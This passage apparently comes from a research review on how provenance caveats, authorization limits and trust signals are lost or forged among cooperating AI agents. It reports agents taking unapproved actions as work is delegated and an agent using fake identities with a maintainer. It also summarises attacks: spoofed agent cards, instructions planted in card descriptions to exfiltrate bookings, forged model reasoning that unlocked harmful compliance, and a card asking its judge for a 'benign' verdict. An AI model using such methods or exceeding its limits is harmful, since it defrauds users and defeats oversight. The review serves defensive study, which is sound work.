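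Romanchuk and Bondar trace the fault to software that classifies information by the channel it arrived through. They propose classifying tools by function instead. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the outside world. A computation, such as a sort, transforms existing observations by fixed rules. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements, which the system should never store as observations. The same fault appears when one agent proposes a claim, another replies that the analysis is correct, and the software marks the claim "validated".

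They also offer a theorem that such circular support is inevitable if the system treats agents' statements and tool outputs as the same kind of thing, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets text from a model influence how much status a claim receives. They argue that better models wouldn't help, because even a perfect model's output is a statement, not an observation. The argument is conceptual, and they don't measure how often this happens or how much harm it does.

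Their diagnosis of the example seems right, but their account of evidence is too strict. A second model's opinion can be informative even though it isn't an observation. If the model labels 80% of genuine requests and 40% of false ones as genuine, then a "genuine" label has a likelihood ratio of 2 and should raise B's belief that the request is genuine from 50% to 67%. The label adds much less if the model works from the same description as B and makes the same mistakes. B needs to know that the result is an opinion, and ideally how often such opinions are right.

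The observer class can also admit misleading information. A search of stored memory is a database query, so it could pass as an observation. But if the memory program dropped the caveat about Alice's approval, the search will return a misleading note even when it works correctly. The software would need to record how the note was written as well as which kind of tool retrieved it.

### Rewriting relays against fixed messages

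Messages can also change as they pass between agents, even when nothing is stored. Zhu and colleagues found that the delivery route had no large effect when the final message was fixed, but could matter when relays could rewrite it. In the rewriting study, which covered 30 tasks and 20,160 calls, 10 of 27 comparisons met the rule for a large effect.

The table shows the percentage-point change in the rate of payments on false claims between the same two routes, for one signing arrangement. All three columns use the same 30 tasks.

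| Model | Fixed message | Relays can rewrite | Rewriting repeated in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | −33.3 | −40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +3.3 | −16.7 | −23.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +3.3 | +6.7 | +6.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.0 | 0.0 | −3.3 |

The last two columns match closely, which suggests that the differences weren't just noise, though both runs used the same tasks. Still, no large effect recurred in three of the four models, so the study doesn't show that any route is safer in general. Lost caveats may explain some of the differences, but Zhu and colleagues didn't isolate their effect.

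They also tried to test all the stages together, but had to exclude the results because some relays had produced wrongly formatted messages. They missed this at first because they had checked only the last agent's output. An operator who inspects only the final message could make the same mistake.

### Following unsupported claims through five agents

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, recorded what happened at every stage of a longer chain. They used claims that annotators of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, had labelled "not enough info" because Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted them. Each claim passed through five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. Some chains used the same model for all five agents. The mixed chain used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, in that order, none with more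 than about 8 billion parameters.

Every agent had instructions to write a "concise verified summary", but none received new evidence or any way to verify the claim. Wording like this could itself encourage a model to present a claim as settled.

Cao and Dou ran each chain in two versions. In the text-only version, an agent saw nothing but the previous agent's text. In the provenance version, it also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and transmission history as separate fields, and had to return them with the claim. An output counted as preserving provenance only if it passed five checks:

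- It was valid JSON, a standard data format, and contained the text of the claim.
- It gave the same support status that the agent had received.
- It named the same source.
- It kept the supplied evidence.
- Its transmission history and count matched the current stage.

The provenance preservation rate is the share of outputs at a given stage that pass all five. Cao and Dou also used a language-inference model to compare each output with the original claim and find details that neither the claim nor the evidence supported. If the original claim is "The film was released in 2002" and an agent adds that it won three awards, one of the two details is unsupported, so the score is 50%.

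| Result at stage five | One model, text only | One model, with provenance | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported details | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |
| Passes all five provenance checks | Not applicable | 91.5% | Not applicable | 99.9% |

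The text-only mixed chain changed the claims far more than the single-model chains did, but that doesn't show that mixing models caused the difference. Most of the change came when Mistral took over at stage four, where the share of outputs that kept the original meaning fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. Cao and Dou tested only one order, so they can't separate Mistral's effect from the effect of its position.

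Granite's 99.9% in the last row comes from comparing each of its outputs with what it received, so it is not the share of claims whose provenance survived the whole chain. Mistral, earlier in the chain, passed the five checks in only 64.6% of its outputs, so at most 64.6% of the mixed chains can have passed at every stage. To find out whether the original status arrived, an operator would have to compare the last record with the first.

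The large improvement in preserving meaning may not come from provenance either. The provenance version asked agents to fill in a record that already contained the claim, which probably encouraged them to copy it, while the text-only version asked for a summary. Testing the same record format without provenance fields would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of provenance. The text-only agents also never received the "not enough info" status, so their results show how claims change, not how often agents drop a status they were given.

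### Limits that weaken as agents delegate work

The same thing can happen to a limit on what an agent may do. If Alice tells B to prepare a refund but not to send it, B may pass on only "handle the refund for order 81". *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this, without attackers or planted instructions, on 600 office tasks in which the user asked for some work and reserved other actions for explicit approval. It classes a limit at each handoff as preserved, weakened or absent. A limit is weakened if, for instance, an agent treats a required approval as already given.

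When supervisors delegated work to other agents, the share of tasks with an unauthorized action rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. A single agent with the same tasks and tools took unauthorized actions in at most 1% of tasks. The added levels raised the completion rate by only 4.6 points. They also brought more agents, handoffs and tool calls, so depth alone may not explain the rise in unauthorized actions. The number of agents doesn't seem to explain it, since networks of two to eight equal peers took unauthorized actions in less than 1% of tasks, though they also completed fewer tasks (86.1%, compared with 97.1% in the supervised systems).

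Xu and colleagues count a run separately, as a near miss, when the limit was weakened or lost before it reached the acting agent but the agent happened not to break it. A system with few violations may therefore still be losing its limits. The counts of unauthorized actions are more reliable than the counts of weakened or lost limits, because fixed rules detect the actions while a language model judges the losses.

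They also compared two defences. One checked every pending action against the user's original request, which reduced unauthorized actions in every model configuration and lowered the completion rate by 1.6 points overall. The other passed a record of permissions down the chain, and each agent could narrow the permissions but not widen them. This blocked up to 54.5% of the actions the task required and lowered the completion rate by up to 36.3 points. Checking against the original request avoids relying on every intermediate agent to restate the limits correctly, but the system has to keep that request and give it to the checker.

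### Repairs that rely on text

The simplest repair is to put the missing caveat back. In a small pilot, Kwon had a model restore lost caveats to notes before a memory program compressed them. The repair changed eight of ten notes and used 23.4% more input tokens, but it didn't improve any of the final results. The model usually put the caveat in brackets, and the memory program removed it.

Adding the caveat after compression avoids that problem, but doesn't control how the reader interprets it. When Hu added a warning to the end of notes that had lost theirs, the models became somewhat more cautious, though much less so than with the original marker. Placing the same warning next to the claim seemed to work better, but that comparison used only four notes per model because the other 11 no longer contained the authorization claim.

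A summariser can keep the wording about verification but separate it from the claim it qualifies. When Hu replaced a weak summariser with a better one, the share of notes containing some wording about verification rose from 59% to 98%, but the models that read the notes became only slightly more cautious. The better summariser often stated the authorization as the main point and moved the caveat to the end, as in the second refund note above, and a keyword search would count such notes as successes.

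Instructions also gave mixed results. Telling summarisers to preserve provenance removed the effect of lost status for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but only reduced it for the Qwen models. Telling the deciding models to accept only verified authorization worked for two larger Qwen models, but it made the smallest Qwen model tested more vulnerable and led Llama to refuse many legitimate requests. An operator would have to test the instruction on each model with both verified and unverified requests to see whether the model got better at telling them apart or just refused more often.

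The form of the caveat can help too. In Kwon's main experiment, each of 60 claims appeared once with its source and certainty in brackets and once with the same information in labelled fields, such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to compress eight notes into 25 words in total, or into 12. The labelled form kept the status more often:

| Model | In brackets | In labelled fields | Difference |
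|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% | +15.8 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% | +15.3 points |

Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing Haiku on them. Labels did better by 15.6 points overall, with better results on 38 claims and worse on one. In further tests, the labels themselves helped both models, but making the note longer had no benefit. Stating the caveat in full sentences helped Haiku by 12.5 points and Sonnet by almost nothing.

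With a limit of 25 words, Haiku kept the verification status of only 44% of the labelled claims. It dropped 45% entirely and stored the other 11% as plain fact, compared with 28% of the bracketed claims. That last difference matters more to B than the difference in overall retention, because B would ask again if a note were missing but might pay if a note made a claim look more certain than it was. However, the limits were extremely tight, and Kwon found only a small effect with looser ones.

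Labels worked less well when sources disagreed. If the customer says Alice approved the refund but the finance system shows she didn't, a single source field has to hold both accounts. The effect of labels also varied by model. When Hu put the status in a JSON field, Qwen2.5-7B's summaries preserved it in 85% to 88% of cases, up from 20% to 25% with ordinary prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 100% with prose to 10% with the field. The status can still be lost if a model has to rewrite the labelled field as text, so Hu recommends carrying it as structured data bound to the claim throughout (discussed in a later section).

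Memory programs can also keep the original wording next to what a model inferred from it. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe how stored text otherwise mixes what people said with what a model concluded, so that a later reader can't separate them. Their system, MEMIR, stores verbatim passages, search cues and factual claims as different types of record, and every claim must link to at least one passage that supports it. In one example, the memory contains a plan for 3 PM and a later update to 4 PM. MEMIR answers with the update and keeps the earlier time as history.

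On BEAM-100K, a test of questions about very long conversations, MEMIR averaged 48.3, compared with 40.7 for the next best system. On questions that required resolving contradictions, it scored 32.3 against 20.6. Jin and colleagues scored answers to questions and didn't measure how often an unverified claim kept its status. A link to the original passage would let B see that the approval came from the customer and that nobody had checked it. If A's message had left that out, B would follow the link and find only the statement that Alice approved the refund.

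## How identities, labels and trust tiers are forged

The warnings in the last section disappeared by accident. An attacker can also deliberately add a signal the sender isn't entitled to, which security researchers call spoofing. To get a refund out of B, an attacker could send a request under A's name, publish a copy of another agent's card, type "finance system" or "trusted" into a message, or write that Alice has already approved the payment.

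None of this requires breaking any cryptography. Each imitation passes because the receiver relies on something that the attacker can also write.

| Forged signal | What the receiver often relies on | What stops the imitation |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's identity | A name or a way of speaking | Software that checks each message against the sender's key |
| Another service's card | The card's format, name and description | A signature that matches a key the client already holds |
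| Declared abilities | The skills the owner lists | A trusted third party's attestation, and limits on what the agent receives |
| A source's name | A familiar-looking name or address | Software that compares the exact address or fetches the record itself |
| A role or tier marker | The wording of the marker | Software that removes markers from incoming text, and tools that ignore them |
| An approval | A sentence reporting it | A proof tied to the action, which the payment tool checks |

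### An agent's identity

According to the review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication. Agents often infer who is speaking from the conversation and each agent's role description. Agent B would therefore accept a request as agent A's if it reads like one of A's, so an attacker only needs a way to get text into the conversation to impersonate A.

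*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) describes an "agent-in-the-middle" that intercepts and rewrites the messages between one victim and the other agents, so the receivers attribute the attacker's words to an agent they expected to hear from. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) later used the same attack to make a team of agents refuse its task, and measured the share of queries refused. A signature over the whole message would expose the rewriting. Encrypted connections, which A2A requires in production, make interception on the network harder, but they don't help if the attacker controls a relay that reads and forwards the messages.

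An attacker can also hide behind a genuine identity further up a chain. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in A2A version 1.0 that remain even if every party follows every rule and turns on every optional protection. They used language models to turn the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks that use only permitted steps. Experts reviewed 15 distinct candidates and upheld 11.

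One of the 11 arises because each agent knows only its immediate caller. Suppose agent A passes part of Alice's job to an attacker's agent, which passes it to a third agent that needs a login. The request for the login goes back up the chain, and Alice receives it from A. She can't tell from the protocol which agent needs the login or how many agents will handle it, and the attacker's agent can copy the login as it passes through. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that identifies the original requester and every link in the chain, along with credentials that only the intended agent can use. They confirmed three of their findings, including this one, in formal models rather than by attacking running systems.

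People can be targets too. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities when dealing with a software maintainer, who rejected the code.

### Cards that pose as another service

A client usually reads an agent's card before it has any other reason to trust the agent. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) gives an early description of the simplest abuse, in which an attacker publishes a forged card on their own domain. Clients that mistake it for the real one send their tasks and data there. AG2 explains that a substituted card can redirect calls to another host, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks.

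A client that checks only the card's format will accept a good copy. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) test this by showing an agent one genuine card and ten near-copies with subtle changes to names or other details. They count the attack as successful unless the agent identifies the genuine card. They report that several of their six kinds of attack, which include this one, succeeded every time against A2A's official demonstration systems for travel, healthcare and finance. These systems probably have fewer safeguards than a bank would use.

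The test is also very hard by design. Nothing in a card's text shows whether it is the original or a copy, so an agent with no outside information would pick the genuine card one time in 11, and the attack would succeed about 91% of the time however capable the model was. The client needs something the forger can't supply, such as a public key it obtained beforehand from the real service rather than from an address in the card.

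AG2's framework makes signing a card and checking its signature separate options, so a service can sign every card while its clients never check the signatures. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, both of the A2A software kits it covers already include functions for signing and checking. The remaining work is mostly deciding which keys to accept.

Red Hat compares an agent's card to a business card, on which anyone can print "doctor". Its Kagenti tool ties a card to the program that serves it. The tool can also limit agents without a verified signature to communicating with the system's control software, so a lookalike that fools a client still can't receive the client's requests. Red Hat is exploring a second signature, made when the software is built, so that an attacker would have to compromise both the build system and the running program's identity. It hasn't published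 measurements of either defense.

### Cards that the model reads as instructions

A genuine, correctly signed card can also be harmful, because the client's software usually copies the card's description into the model's input, and the model may follow a sentence in it as an instruction.

*Agent Card Poisoning*, by Keysight, a company that sells network-testing tools, simulates this with a hotel booking. A host agent fetches and stores the cards of several remote agents before any customer appears. When a customer submits a name, travel dates and payment details, the host puts the request, all the stored cards and a list of its tools in one prompt. Instructions planted in one card's description lead the model to produce a plan that sends the whole booking to an outside address, then delegates it as usual, so the customer probably wouldn't notice. Keysight gives no success rate, so this shows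 only that the attack worked in its own simulation.

The host loads every stored card before it chooses an agent, so a malicious card could influence the model even if the host would never have chosen the agent behind it.

Such cards seem to be rare in public so far. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two people labelled the cards independently from their text, agreed on 300, and settled the rest by discussion. They classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency-analysis agent, included an instruction to rank that agent first for certain requests, worded much like the advertising around it. The search couldn't cover private catalogues, where companies may keep many of their agents.

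To test detection, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took 60 benign cards from this collection and made ten altered versions of each, one for every kind of manipulation on their list. Nine language models then judged the cards. An altered card counted as caught only if the judge rated it at least as serious as its label. For the real cards, any rating other than benign counted. Four of the nine judges performed as follows:

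| Judge | Altered cards caught | Their unaltered originals flagged | Real untrustworthy cards caught | Real benign cards flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 82.1% | 0.7% |

The last two columns are more informative about everyday use. On real cards, a flag from GPT-5.5 has a likelihood ratio of about 18 (89.3 / 5.0), but because only 28 of the 310 cards deserved a flag, just 25 of the 39 it flagged (64%) did. Haiku caught all 28 but also flagged 129 benign cards, so only 18% of its flags were right. An operator who blocked every card Haiku flagged would lose almost half of the legitimate agents.

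A judge is also a language model reading the attacker's text, and one of the ten manipulations is a request to the judge for a "benign" verdict. GPT-5.5 caught 97% of these cards, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 60% and the small Mistral Nemo 20%. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues give the judge no tools or memory, so a card can't make it do anything except return a wrong verdict, but a wrong "benign" verdict is enough to get the card through. The study measures only detection, so it doesn't show how many of these cards would have misled an agent that read them.

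Checking the card's signature can't stop this attack, because the attacker may be the card's rightful owner. In Keysight's simulation, ordinary software that allowed payment details to go only to the chosen hotel agent would have blocked the leak, whatever the model had planned.

### Declared abilities

Lotfi and colleagues point out that an agent can claim expertise in a sensitive field, receive confidential data and return invented results without causing a protocol error, because A2A has no way to attest to the skills on an agent's card. For example, an agent that claimed to verify refunds could collect B's customer records and approve every refund.

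An agent can also hide abilities that it has. Li and colleagues call this capability cloaking and define it as a difference between two lists:

hidden abilities = actual abilities − declared abilities

The experiment measures how much worse an otherwise honest team does on ordinary tasks when one dishonest agent is added. This would catch an agent that spoils the work, but it could miss one that does its job well while quietly copying the data.

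Some false descriptions can be detected from the text alone. A weather assistant that also offers cryptocurrency transfers looks odd, for example, and GPT-5.5 caught 95% of the altered cards with skills unrelated to the agent's purpose. It also caught 98% of those with deceptive skills, but a judge that sees only the text can't distinguish a false claim about checking refunds from a true one with the same wording.

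Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party sign a statement about each skill, tied to the agent, its key and a period of validity. The client would look up the third party's key in its own list, so that a forger couldn't vouch for itself. The statement would make a named party accountable for the claim, but it wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves once it has the work.

### A trusted source's name

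A forger who knows that models favour certain sources can use one of their names or a close imitation. Khan and colleagues found that models usually treat a source's brand name, web address and social media handle alike if they look similar. Models seem to respond partly to how a name looks, so a fake resembling a familiar name might be trusted more than a genuine but unfamiliar handle. But the study tested only real names, so the size of the risk from invented lookalikes is unknown.

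Another test replaced the names with credentials. Models consistently preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They responded less predictably to follower counts, and some favoured sources with fewer followers. A forger can fake a high h5-index as easily as a journal's name.

Some forgeries replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet that a person can't tell apart from the originals. GPT-5.5 caught all 60 altered cards with such character tricks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite caught only 72%. Ordinary software is better suited to this check because it can convert lookalike letters to a standard form, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues do before their automatic checks, and compare an address exactly with the expected one.

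Even the correct address may just be text the sender typed. If A writes that the finance system approved a refund, B's software can verify that only by fetching the record from the finance system or checking that system's signature on it.

### Role and tier markers

The word "trusted" in a message is ordinary text, so anyone who can write to the message can add it. Software can make the label harder to forge by deleting the word from incoming messages and inserting its own marker where outsiders can't write. Language model developers made a similar change. Early users typed "User:" and "Assistant:" as plain text to show the model whose turn it was. In later systems, software inserted special markers that users couldn't control.

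In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to rank messages by these markers. The developer's system message outranks the user's message, which outranks text from tools, such as web pages and search results. The model should use tool text as information but not obey it. If a web page contains an instruction to upload a file, the agent should treat it as part of the page's content.

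Attackers try to make tool text pass for the user's. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) includes a "user impersonation" attack, in which a malicious tool adds an instruction to its result. In one example, the agent follows it and changes a phone number in a file of personal information. Whether such an attack works depends on whether the model identifies roles by role markers or by how the text sounds.

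Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether text with a forged source could mislead six OpenAI models: two open-weight ones, o4-mini and three versions of GPT-5, all since superseded. In one experiment, an agent that could run commands had to summarise a web page containing a planted request to send a secret file to an outside server. When the request was disguised as the user's, it succeeded in 0% to 2% of attempts, except in the smaller open-weight model, where the rate was 26%. When the page also contained text imitating the model's own private reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

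The same forgery worked in ordinary chat. Adding forged reasoning to the user's message raised the models' average compliance with 313 harmful requests to 60%, from at most 4% with or without standard attacks.

The forgery's success depended far more on the wording of the forged reasoning than on its argument. Reasoning that gave absurd grounds for complying succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% when the grounds were plausible. When another model reworded the reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the target model's characteristic phrasing, success fell from 61% to 10%.

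Ye and colleagues then studied the internal activity of four open-weight models. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a probe to identify the marker from that activity. Because the words were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. They next applied the probe to real user messages wrapped in the marker for tool output. It still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

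The probe's reading also predicted whether attacks would succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the planted command stayed the same while the text around it varied. When the probe's reading of the command as user text was lowest, 2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 70% when it was highest. Sometimes simply stating that the text came from the user raised the reading. Such statements appeared in 24% of the 212 framings but in all of the top 5%.

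The further a passage was from the start of the input, the less the probe registered it as a system message, and inserting real system markers made no difference. This may explain why instructions late in a long system message have less effect.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles doesn't exist inside the model, and that models resist familiar attacks only because they have memorised them. The first claim seems too strong. Changing the marker lowered the "user" reading somewhat, and a simple probe may miss information that the model uses in another form. In the experiments by Liao and colleagues described earlier, even a written label changed some choices in the right direction. The second claim has more support. Ye and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers achieved success rates close to 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark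 scores.

Models don't reliably respect even markers that outsiders can't type, so they are unlikely to do better with the word "trusted" in ordinary text. A system should therefore never release a payment on the basis of a trust tier alone.

### A claim of approval

The easiest forgery is a sentence claiming that someone important has approved the request. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, defines impersonation as adding a phrase that falsely attributes the request to an authority, such as an administrator. A model that sees only the text can't verify that the approval happened, only judge whether it is plausible.

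The earlier experiments had mixed results. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, unsupported authority wording had no effect on payment requests for false claims, while Kumar's "verified source" notes overturned many correct answers. Claimed authority may sway a model's answer to a question more easily than its decision to pay, but the two studies also used different models and wording.

An attacker may also be able to exploit a genuine approval. A2A lets an agent group related tasks under a context identifier, so that earlier information, including approvals, carries over between them. Lotfi and colleagues found that these contexts have no owner, so any logged-in client that knows the identifier can add a task. If Alice has approved a refund in a context, an attacker could add a second request there, and the agent's model might treat her approval as covering both. They propose that the server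 record who created each context and reject anyone the owner hasn't admitted. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on a fix.

Forged approvals also cause trouble for systems that adjust permissions to the level of trust. Shi and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if the following ratio is high enough:

safety margin = (trust in its beliefs × trust in its intentions) / risk of the action

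In an invented example, B's software rates its trust in B's beliefs at 0.4, its trust in B's intentions at 0.9 and the risk of the refund at 0.5. The margin is 0.72, which is below the threshold of 1, so the software blocks the payment. If a forged approval raises trust in B's beliefs to 0.9, the margin becomes 1.62 and the payment goes through. The forged approval would not have changed a fixed limit on refunds. The formula can be useful only if the trust figures come from checks that a forger can't influence.

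The payment tool's verification rule, described earlier, stops both made-up approvals and approvals reused from another order, unless the attacker controls enough approvers.

### What forgery does to the weight of a signal

The tag from the first section appeared on 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. Its likelihood ratio was 18, so it raised a belief of 50% to about 95%. Now suppose that forgers learn to copy the tag, and it appears on half of the false claims:

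likelihood ratio = 90 / 50 = 1.8

posterior probability = 1.8 / (1 + 1.8) ≈ 64%

A reader who hasn't noticed the forgery is still 95% confident in a tagged claim, which is about 30 percentage points too high. The error is larger for claims that were unlikely to begin with. If only one claim in ten is true, the tag should now raise confidence to about 17%, but this reader raises it to 67%.

Of 500 true and 500 false refund claims, 450 true and 250 false claims now carry the tag. If B pays 120 dollars for each tagged claim, its losses on false claims rise from 3,000 to 30,000 dollars. The tag still carries some information, since B accepts 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones, but that gap has fallen from 85 percentage points to 40.

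This calculation assumes that the forgers only tag false claims that B would have received anyway, but they may also send more claims. If they add 500 tagged false claims to the original 1,000, then 450 true claims and 525 false ones carry the tag. A tagged claim is then only 46% likely to be true, because the forgers have lowered the prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio.

A software check can restore much of the tag's reliability. In the first case, 25 false claims already had tags, and forgers added tags to 225 more. If a signature check removes nine in ten of the forged tags and no others, about 48 false claims are still tagged, and a tagged claim is about 90% likely to be true.

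B's operator might also spot the forgery without knowing which claims are false, because the share of claims with the tag would jump from 47.5% to 70%. If the share rose slowly, though, it could look like ordinary senders were adopting the tag.

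## How repetition, popularity and reputation scores are mistaken for evidence

A false claim can look well supported even if nobody forges anything. Suppose agent A tells agent B that Alice approved the refund on order 81, and agents C and D then tell B the same thing. The three messages are separate pieces of evidence only if A, C and D learned of the approval independently.

### When agreement counts as evidence

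Say each agent reports an approval in 75% of the cases where Alice gave one and in 25% of the cases where she didn't. One report has a likelihood ratio of 3 and should raise B's belief from 50% to 75%. If A, C and D each asked Alice separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, the ratios multiply:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and 27 / 28 ≈ 96%

If C and D only copied A, their messages would have matched A's whether or not A was right. So each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1, and B's belief should stay at 75%. If B counts the copies as independent, its belief rises to 96%.

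B often won't know whether the others copied. If there is an even chance that they did, B will receive three matching reports for about 59% of true claims and 13% of false ones. The ratio is then 4.4, and B's belief should be about 82%, which is closer to the figure for one report than for three independent reports.

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) connects this reasoning to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. Three independent agents that are each right 75% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time, while three copies of one such agent are still right only 75% of the time. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. For example, three independent agents that are each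 right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35% of the time.

Raja proposes that a shared knowledge base should treat two routes by which a claim arrived as corroborating each other only if they share no agent, program or source. Even then, the increase in trust is capped, and at least one route must meet a minimum standard by itself. This test is sensible, but a claim can pass it without independent support, for example if two websites copied the same press release. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, point out that agents may also share a model, a prompt or retrieved documents, so their agreement can be one piece of evidence repeated several times.

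### Repetition without a second source

In the experiments with invented facts described earlier, models preferred a government agency's record to a social media user's. Schuster and colleagues then tested whether a majority of social media users could overturn that preference, and whether the cause was the number of users or the number of times the model read the claim. They compared three arrangements, each with one conflicting record from a government agency:

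| Arrangement | What the model reads from social media | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in two records | Two identical records, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Majority in one record | One record that names both users | 6.2 points |
| Repetition | Two identical records from the same user | 30.0 points |

Every model switched to the social media version in the first and third arrangements but kept its preference for the agency in the second. The first two arrangements contain the same evidence (two users against one agency) and differ only in how often the record appears. The third adds no new source, yet it has almost as large an effect as two users in separate records. Most of the models' apparent respect for a majority therefore seems to be a response to repetition.

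Repeating an unsourced record was usually enough for it to beat a record with a named source. Such repetition could occur without an attacker, for example if agent B has agent A's message in its inbox and a copy in stored memory.

Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of each source, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking of sources.

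They had more success with training. They made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models, and froze the first as a teacher. The teacher read each pair of conflicting records once. The student read the same pair with one record repeated, and training pushed its answer probabilities towards the teacher's. A second part of the objective kept the student close to the teacher when nothing was repeated:

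loss = 0.2 × (difference without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference with repetition)

The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the method gave these results:

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before and after | Preference for government without repetition, before and after |
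|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The headline figures, a 79.2% reduction in repetition bias with 72.5% of the original preference kept, come from the first row. In the second row, the preference for government almost tripled, so the method changed the model's preferences as well as protecting them.

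The result comes from one small model and exact copies, which software could have deleted. Schuster and colleagues note that real collections are harder to clean this way, and they don't know whether the training would work there. The method also teaches a model to discount repetition, which is different from teaching it to recognise independent confirmation.

### Peer pressure without peers

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models conformed more to their peers as more of them gave the same answer. When the peers gave different answers, adding more of them had little effect on Llama 3 8B's performance. The models may have been deferring to a majority or responding to repetition, since each extra peer who agreed also added another copy of the answer.

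Hu and Qu separated the two by removing the speaker. They asked six open-weight models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) questions from seven datasets. Each model then read six inserted lines and answered again. In the main test, the lines asserted the wrong option the model had rated most likely, and in another version they asserted the right one.

| Text before the second answer | Right answers abandoned when the lines are wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the lines are right |
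|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check (no answer asserted) | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders (no answer asserted) | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| "The answer is X", with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| The same from numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

A bare assertion overturned two thirds of the models' right answers. Attributing it to numbered people made it slightly less effective, while attributing it to the expert panel added 12.9 points. The panel also led to more corrections when it was right, so models were more willing to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong.

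Persuasion by the wrong answer explains only part of the 66.5%. When the unattributed lines endorsed the right answer a model had already given, the model still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. Some of these models evidently give unstable answers when they answer again after reading any inserted text.

The experiment is also better evidence about the effect of asserting a claim than about the effect of repeating it. In a smaller test with two models, a single line with no speaker overturned 91.6% of right answers, while six identical lines overturned 74.7%. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines start to look like tampering. With separately named speakers, the rate rose from 51.3% for one speaker to 62.7% for six, which was still below the rate for one unattributed line. Schuster and colleagues' comparison is clearer evidence that repeating a claim makes it more persuasive.

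How the text was presented mattered more than whether a person seemed to be speaking. When Hu and Qu attributed the same six lines to a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference, the lines overturned 85% to 99% of right answers. When they called the lines an "unrelated random string", the rate fell to 52%, which is still high for text the model had been told was irrelevant.

An operator couldn't easily catch these errors by looking for low confidence. After switching to a wrong answer, the models gave it an average probability of 92%, and their confidence beforehand hardly predicted which answers would change. However, these were small models answering without reasoning first, and Soffer and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers.

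Some conformity may still depend on having an audience. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that four of six models tended to conform more when voting was public, which repeated text alone wouldn't explain. Models also conformed more to a speaker when other peers endorsed that speaker. Praise from C and D might therefore give A more influence over B, even if C and D know nothing about the refund.

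### Circulation, followers and ratings

Popularity has the same independence problem. Someone who follows an account because a million others do adds one to the count without checking anything the account publishes.

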